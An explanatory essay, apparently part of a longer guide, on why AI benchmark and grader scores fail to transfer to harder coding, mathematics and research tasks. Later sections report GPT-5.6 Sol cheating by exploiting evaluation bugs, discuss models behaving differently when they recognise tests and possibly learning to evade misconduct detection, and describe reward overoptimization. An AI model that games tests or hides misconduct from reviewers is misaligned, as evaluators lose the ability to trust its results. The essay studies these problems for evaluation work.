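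The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others because the code broke something else or did not solve the problem.

The 24 points already include a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes for these problems. The projects had merged all 47, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

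Before the correction, the average gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that of every 100 AI attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34 acceptable changes.

| Out of 100 AI attempts | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Failed the tests | 0 (assumed) | 42 | 42 |

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that maintainers turn down 32% of acceptable changes but never accept an unacceptable one. If they also accepted 10% of the unacceptable changes that passed the tests, the number of acceptable changes t would satisfy

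23 = 0.68t + 0.1(58 − t)

which gives t = 30 and a gap of 28 points instead of 24.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which alone would put the gap anywhere between 15 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some human changes that their project had already merged, in which case 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

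METR also tried a looser standard, counting any change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met it. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores, so disagreements over final details don't explain most of the gap.

### Why the 24 points may not carry over

The corrected gap varied widely around the average, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is too large to be chance, but a single maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the pytest gap may reflect that person's standards as well as the project's. An evaluator who subtracted the average of 24 points from the test score on a fourth project could easily be off by 20 points.

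The gap also differed between models, which affects rankings. METR converted both scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
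| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 came second according to the tests but tied for last according to the maintainers, who more often objected to the quality of its code. The individual horizons are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR considers only the overall difference in level well established. It has weak evidence that the maintainers' scores are also rising more slowly than the test scores.

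METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each agent had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automated tools they normally use, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes. The results cover one agent setup and models released by September 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer models.

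### Tests that reject correct code

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such changes on 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. These changes were not a random sample, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. At that rate, about 8 of the 42 failing attempts in the table above would be acceptable, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 16.

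Other evidence suggests that the tests often reject correct code on the hardest problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

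In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name for the function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

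The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and selecting those problems made faulty tests more likely to turn up. The audit left 362 of the 500 problems unexamined and found faults in about 82, or 16% of the 500. A faulty test also doesn't mean that every solution it rejected was correct, which may partly explain why METR found so few valid solutions among the failures. Another reason may be that maintainers expect more than working code.

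OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the collection's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are again too strict, while others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. Human engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with only 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. An evaluator who relied on the agents alone would have underestimated how often the tests accept incomplete solutions.

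The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). If about 219 tasks are broken, 512 are sound, so at least 75 of its passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and the model may have guessed unstated requirements in others.

A model can also pass an unfair test because it saw the solution in training. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its reasoning included an option that the tests required. That option was missing from the description but appeared in the software's release notes. A pass on such a problem is evidence of memory rather than programming skill, and it won't carry over to new software.

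### Research that runs but answers nothing

In research, a program can check even less of what matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

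The agents completed all the engineering. They set up the software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. An evaluator who checked only whether the code ran and reproduced the numbers would have passed both projects. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and had drawn broad negative conclusions from those tests. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures.

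Two questions are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider both papers clear rejections, and they have published the reviews so that others can judge.

Anonymous peer review would avoid those biases, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply that a paper rejected by one committee had about a 17% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted ten papers, each with that chance, at least one would be accepted 84% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues warn that developers can report such acceptances without disclosing the rejections.

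The agents also had AI reviewers. One was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but listed the most serious ones among numerous minor points. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have matched the experts equally well. To find out whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, an evaluator could give it papers that experts rate highly, including the two original ones.

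### Proofs with and without a machine check

In mathematics, a program such as Lean can sometimes check the whole argument. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is more than the 127 solutions Hindustan Times reported, perhaps because OpenAI has kept adding proofs.

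A complete Lean proof is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that human readers still have to confirm that the proof adds no unjustified assumptions and that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. If a theorem is about all networks and its formal version accidentally excludes infinite ones, Lean can accept a correct proof of a weaker result.

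Lean also doesn't check whether a manuscript is readable or credits earlier work. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that a mathematician who tried to read one of the manuscripts found it so unclear that he would have rejected it for a journal. After a smaller release in August 2026, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American criticised OpenAI's publicity for overlooking two recent papers on one of the problems. Like the maintainers' objections to code that passes its tests, these complaints can be justified even when every step of the proof is correct.

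OpenAI withdrew three October manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

### Why the unchecked proofs need their own error rate

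The proofs with a Lean check are poor anchor tasks for the others because nearly all the wrong proofs are in the unchecked group. A wrong proof can't get a complete Lean check of the theorem it claims.

Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong and Lean confirms 42 of the 90 correct ones. The checked group then contains no errors, while 10 of the 58 unchecked results are wrong, or 17%. In general, if e is the share of all results that are wrong and c is the share that Lean has confirmed, then

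error rate among unchecked results = e / (1 − c)

The unchecked results are therefore less reliable than the collection as a whole, and applying the checked group's error rate of zero to them would hide every error.

The share of proofs that have been checked also seems to vary between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If some fields have almost no checked proofs, reweighting the checked proofs can't make them representative of those fields.

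OpenAI also chose which results to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because some published results may be wrong and some unpublished ones may be correct but unimportant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

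The August release shows how much selection can matter. All ten of its results had complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection, and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many attempts failed. Anyone who took ten correct proofs out of ten as a measure of the model's reliability would have expected too much of the October release, most of which has no Lean proofs.

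Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Specialists could replace this guess with an estimate by examining a random sample of the roughly 216 families without a Lean proof. If they found a serious error in 3 of 30 families, the estimated error rate among unchecked families would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%. Assuming the Lean-checked families are right, the estimate for all 372 families would be 6%, with an interval from about 1% to 15%. It would be better to sample families than manuscripts, because one error can affect several related manuscripts.

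### Model graders for informal proofs

Specialists would need a long time to read even 30 families of research mathematics, so an evaluator may want a model to grade the unchecked proofs. There is little evidence about how well this works at research level. The test set built from First Proof's refereed solutions has only 16 proofs.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent October results. Channel 24 reports that the model called it a serious hallucination and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. If the result turns out to be right, the model was wrong to dismiss it. Otherwise, the model may have found the error, or it may reject any claim to have solved a famous problem.

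The October release could provide a better test. An evaluator could remove the Lean proofs from the checked results and ask a model to grade only the informal manuscripts. The roughly 156 checked families would give a fairly precise estimate of a, the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so the evaluator could also include the withdrawn manuscripts and the unrevised versions of the 14 others.

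The three withdrawn manuscripts and the 14 revisions would not be enough to estimate f, the share of incorrect proofs that the grader accepts, because the manuscripts share one error and some of the revisions only clarified a hypothesis or corrected a citation. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of the checked proofs and 60% of the unchecked ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction then implies that 71% of the unchecked proofs are correct if f is 10%, but only 50% if f is 40%. The evaluator could narrow this range by having specialists look for errors in a random sample of the unchecked proofs that the grader accepted.

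## Recognise where transfer fails in open-ended evaluation

Maintainers can say whether they would merge a code change, and specialists can usually find an error in a proof with enough time. Evaluators have much less to check against when they grade research ideas, long reports and other open-ended work. A scale carried over to such work can fail because the grader can't judge the work, developers have optimised a system for the score, the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, or people disagree about what makes the work good.

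### Graders that cannot answer the question

A grader can mark an answer by working out the right answer itself and comparing the two. This works on most anchor tasks because a capable grader can answer them. On harder target tasks, the grader has no correct answer of its own to compare with.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured the difference using 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts gave three verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. Krumdick and colleagues then dropped the 14% of cases on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

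Five of the models also acted as graders. In one test, a grader received a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as kappa, where 0 is chance agreement.

| What GPT-4o saw besides the two answers | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
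| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Ignoring ties, a kappa of 0.30 means picking the correct answer about 65% of the time, and 0.83 means about 92%. When given an expert's answer, GPT-4o graded well even on questions it had got wrong, so its main weakness was not knowing the right answer. Its own wrong answer also made its grading worse. Without an expert's answer, all five graders agreed less with the experts on questions they had answered incorrectly.

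A grader that judges answers better when it can solve the question itself can look much more accurate on anchor tasks than it will be on the targets. Suppose it picks the correct answer 89% of the time on questions it can solve and 65% of the time on questions it can't. If it can solve 80% of the anchor questions but only 10% of the target questions, its accuracy falls from 84% to 67%, although its skill on each kind of question is unchanged. An evaluator can anticipate this drop by having the grader answer the anchor questions itself, then reporting its grading accuracy separately for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it got wrong is the better guide to how well it will grade unsolved questions.

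GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer graders can answer more questions, but they can still misjudge work whose faults they identify. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model graders with experts on students' mathematics. In two of the cases it analyses, the grader named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. More mathematical knowledge wouldn't fix that, because the grader gave too much credit for a plausible approach or a correct final answer, while the experts required the steps in the rubric. An evaluator can look for the same fault on target tasks, without an answer key, by checking whether the grader's marks match its written comments.

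A grader's reliability can also depend on who wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether a model grader could stand in for a human marker. The grader passed on human-written solutions, with a score of 0.60, but failed on model-written ones, with a score of 0.00. The samples were small, with only 15 model-written solutions in a related comparison. Still, a grader chosen for its performance on students' work could be unsuitable for marking AI systems.

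### The reply that checking is easier than solving

A grader can sometimes recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors from 8,051 takes longer. Nie and colleagues found that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, and that GPT-4o checked answers somewhat better than chance even on questions it had answered incorrectly.

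Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this advantage arises. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, but their ability to check them declined more slowly.

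The advantage disappears when a model has seen too little about a fact to state it or check it. Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked the models about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models did worst on lottery numbers, which people seldom write about. Training data can't contain a fact that nobody has discovered, so the advantage doesn't extend to open research questions.

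Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer if asked for it, but accepted both the old and the new answers as correct. A grader with this fault could pass a report that relied on superseded findings.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between checking facts, checking computations and judging taste. The reply is strongest for computations, where the grader can follow a definite procedure. Research proofs are a harder case because referees still miss errors, even though following an argument is usually easier than inventing it. Readers may prefer good writing that they couldn't produce themselves, but no objective measure can confirm that the preference is right. Evaluators can test the reply on their own kind of task by measuring how well a grader marks anchor questions that it can't answer.

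### Verified references and their limits

A model can write the reference answers a grader uses, but Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' average kappa was 0.69 with references written by experts and 0.61 with references written by GPT-4o and confirmed by experts, with overlapping margins of error. The average was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references.

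Checking references is worth the effort, though it takes time. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Writing and verifying each new finance question and its answer took about an hour.

An unreliable reference may still be good enough to rank answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving graders false solutions made their marks much less accurate but didn't eliminate their agreement with human markers on how to rank the answers. This fits the difference between claims about order and claims about probability, although the physics questions came from school examinations and textbooks.

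Nobody can supply a verified reference for an unsolved question, so the evaluator has to rely on experts' judgments of the answers. A poor grader saves the experts little work. In prediction-powered inference with the best weight and unlimited graded answers, the grader reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its scores and the experts' labels. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer. If ρ is also about 0.16, the grader reduces the number of labels needed by less than 3%, compared with about half if ρ were 0.7.

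### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Selecting answers by their score can change what a high score means, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a grader gives 0.95 to every correct answer and to a few persuasive wrong ones. Half the problems are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are correct | 50% | 0.1% |
| Attempts that are wrong but persuasive | 1% | 1% |

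If the system makes one attempt at each problem, 96% of the answers that score 0.95 are correct, because nearly all of them are answers to easy problems. If it instead makes 1,000 attempts at each problem and submits one of those with the highest score, almost every hard problem also yields an answer that scores 0.95, but only about 9% of those answers are correct. The share of all submitted answers scoring 0.95 that are correct then falls to 54%.

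A calibration map fitted on single attempts would still give 0.96. To avoid this, the evaluator should select the anchor answers the same way as the target answers. If the system will submit the best of 1,000 attempts on the target tasks, the evaluator should fit the map on the best of 1,000 attempts at each anchor problem. The anchors also have to include enough hard problems, since a set of easy ones would hide the effect.

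### Training on the score

Training can make persuasive wrong answers more common. If their share in the example rose from 1% to 20% on both kinds of problem and the share of correct attempts stayed the same, only 56% of single attempts scoring 0.95 would be correct. The average score would rise even though the system solved no more problems.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one scoring model in place of human judgment, trained other models to imitate it, and then optimised answers for the imitations' scores. As they optimised harder, the original model's scores first rose and then levelled off or fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. When they chose the best of n answers, the gain in the original score approximately followed

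gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the system usually writes, and α and β depend on the scoring model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4. These experiments used a model to measure "true" quality, so they show how far a scoring model departs from the model it imitates, but not how far either departs from what people want.

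Developers now use model graders to supply training rewards for tasks without exact answers. In their survey of such training, Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. The risk grows if the system, its tasks and its grader change together, because they may adapt to one another while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines. This argument explains how the problem could arise but doesn't establish how often it does. Paleka and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem when they adjusted forecasts to pass consistency checks and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

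An evaluator can detect the problem by keeping some expert labels out of training and selection. If the grader's average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while experts find that the share of correct answers has risen only from 50% to 52%, most of the rise in the score doesn't reflect more correct answers. A second grader can give an earlier warning if it doesn't share the first one's errors. The calibration map also needs fresh labels after each round of training, particularly for high-scoring answers, because it describes the system before that round.

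### Systems that recognise a test

Companies that pay crowd workers to label data often mix in questions with known answers to estimate how accurate each worker is on the rest. The estimate is too high if workers spot these test questions and take more care over them.

AI systems may also behave differently on tasks that they recognise as tests. Let u be the share of tasks a system gets right when it recognises a test, and v the share it gets right otherwise. If it recognises a share r_A of the anchor tasks and r_T of the target tasks as tests, and the tasks are equally hard, then

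anchor accuracy − target accuracy = (r_A − r_T)(u − v)

The bias depends on both factors. A system that recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless causes none.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both were better at recognising tests in transcripts of a system carrying out a task than in transcripts of a chat. These results cover older models that had been asked to look for tests, so they don't show how often a model notices one unprompted. The study also didn't measure u − v.

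METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its post gives no rate for this reasoning and no estimate of how much it changed the results.

To measure the change in behaviour, an evaluator needs tasks with known answers that look like the target tasks. The evaluator can randomly present half of them as ordinary work and the other half as obvious tests. If the system gets 65 of 100 right as ordinary work and 80 of 100 right as tests, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 27. The 65% is the better estimate for the target tasks. Work that people have finished but not published is a good source of these tasks because it is genuine.

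A simple classifier can help test whether the existing anchors are good enough for this purpose. When Afrin and Shihab trained one on the words of the questions, it nearly always separated two domains perfectly. If a classifier can tell the anchor tasks from the target tasks, a capable system probably can too. If it can't, that is weaker evidence that the system can't either, since the system may notice things the classifier misses.

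Measurements of misconduct are also harder to interpret because they depend on how well reviewers recognise violations. If a system breaks the rules in 20% of attempts and reviewers catch 90% of the violations, the detected rate is 18%. If they catch only 45%, the detected rate is 9%, and the system seems to have improved. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether they have, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Reviewers can estimate their detection rate by checking runs with planted violations, but the estimate applies only to violations like the planted ones.

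### Ratings of research ideas

For some work, even a competent and impartial grader has no single standard to apply. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected an unusually large body of evidence on this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They gave 26 language models the research questions from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The preprints' authors then rated five hypotheses each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

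Three model graders rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, and all three graders tended to give scores just above the middle of the scale. Bao and colleagues also tested whether graders could pick which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. The grader with access to a literature search, o4-mini Deep Research, was right on 55% of pairs for probability and only 43% for novelty. These results were poor partly because graders gave different hypotheses nearly identical scores.

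People disagree about research too. Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers ranked a pair of papers the same way 61% of the time, using data from 26,731 conference submissions. If ratings follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, close to the best model grader's 0.35. But the two figures come from different tasks, since the reviewers judged whole papers and the scientists judged short hypotheses. Each scientist received hypotheses based on their own paper, so the survey also doesn't show how often two scientists would agree about the same hypothesis.

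A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better than the untrained graders. In biology, it picked the scientist's preferred hypothesis on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The ratings therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, but a model that learns it also learns the raters' biases. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered such hypotheses less novel. Bao and colleagues caution that research communities keep revising their criteria, so a model of current taste can become outdated.

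### Facts and values

An experiment may settle whether a hypothesis is true, but how much its probability of being true should count relative to its novelty depends on what people value. In Bao and colleagues' analysis, an extra point for probability was associated with an increase of 0.31 in willingness to adopt an idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers gave probability more weight than social scientists did.

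Two scientists can therefore agree on every rating and still choose different ideas. In the invented example below, the first scientist weights probability at 0.31 and novelty at 0.12, while the second weights both at 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Novelty | First scientist's total | Second scientist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 2.53 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 2.39 | 2.4 |

The first scientist prefers A and the second prefers B. More evidence about the hypotheses might change the ratings, but it can't show which weights are right. If a grader gives only an overall score, readers can't see which weights it used.

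In *EO-Agents*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) found that model graders also agree least on the quality that depends most on values. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 160 AI-written hypotheses about Earth observation from 1 to 5. Tractability is how ready a study is to be carried out with current methods.

| Quality | Correlation between the graders | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
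| Tractability | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Novelty | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Importance | 0.35 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.2 scored importance about 0.6 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A constant difference doesn't affect the correlation, so the graders must also have disagreed about which hypotheses were more important.

Ghazanfari and colleagues nonetheless describe the rankings as stable, because the scores of 159 of the 160 hypotheses varied by at most two points across graders and conditions. That is weak evidence, since two points on a five-point scale can separate an average hypothesis from one of the best. If the two graders' scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.35, their lists of the 40 most important hypotheses would have only about 16 in common, compared with 10 by chance.

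Missing information caused some of the disagreement. When the graders also saw descriptions of the datasets that each hypothesis would use, their weighted kappa for importance rose from 0.14 to 0.24, and the share of hypotheses to which they gave the same score rose from 37% to 63%. In Majumdar's terms, this part of the uncertainty belonged to δ_r, which further information removes. The remaining disagreement could be a difference in values or a mistake by either grader. No people rated the hypotheses, so the data can't separate the two.

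With human raters, an evaluator can better separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If the raters' scores move closer together after they all see the same evidence, they had disagreed partly about facts. The evaluator can then ask for separate ratings of the factual questions, such as whether an idea has already been published, what a study would cost and how likely the hypothesis is to be true. If raters agree on those answers but still disagree about the overall choice, they probably disagree about values. Averaging their ratings would then produce a standard that perhaps nobody holds. The evaluator should name the group whose judgment the score predicts, collect labels from that group, and report a separate score for any other group that matters.

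### A time horizon from 11 to over 270 hours

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depends mainly on how METR counts those attempts.

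| Attempts with detected cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding without cheating in three, cheating in four and failing in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and shorter than it under the third.

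Counting cheating as failure estimates the length of tasks the model completes without cheating. This probably underestimates what the model could do if it always worked honestly, since it might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success assumes it would have solved all of them. Apart from sampling error and undetected cheating, the horizon for honest work should therefore lie between 11.3 hours and the highest estimate. Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't reliably give the right value within that range, because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

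METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on results OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions.

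More runs would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to decide what to do about cheating. To estimate what the model can do without cheating, METR would need attempts where the model couldn't or didn't cheat on the same long tasks.

### An index rated by the company's own models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published such evidence, an index of how far its research and development is automated. It estimated that the share of this work that its model Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

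The rating models may favour work by similar models, as Nie and colleagues' graders overrated answers from their own model. But a constant tendency to credit Claude with work that people led can't explain the increase. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with, say, 10% of such work throughout, the index would have been near 10% in February, not below 1%. Error could explain most of the rise only if the raters became more likely to credit Claude for the same kind of work, or if the work became harder to classify. Either is possible, since new versions of a model can grade differently, and people and models may now share tasks in ways that make it less clear who led.

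Anthropic could test the first possibility by having the same version of the rating model assess work from both months. It could test the second by asking staff to classify a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. Staff might still disagree about who led a project if, for example, a researcher chose the question and Claude designed and ran the experiments. The index's 26% will have a clear meaning only if staff apply its definition of leading a project consistently and Anthropic reports how often they agree.
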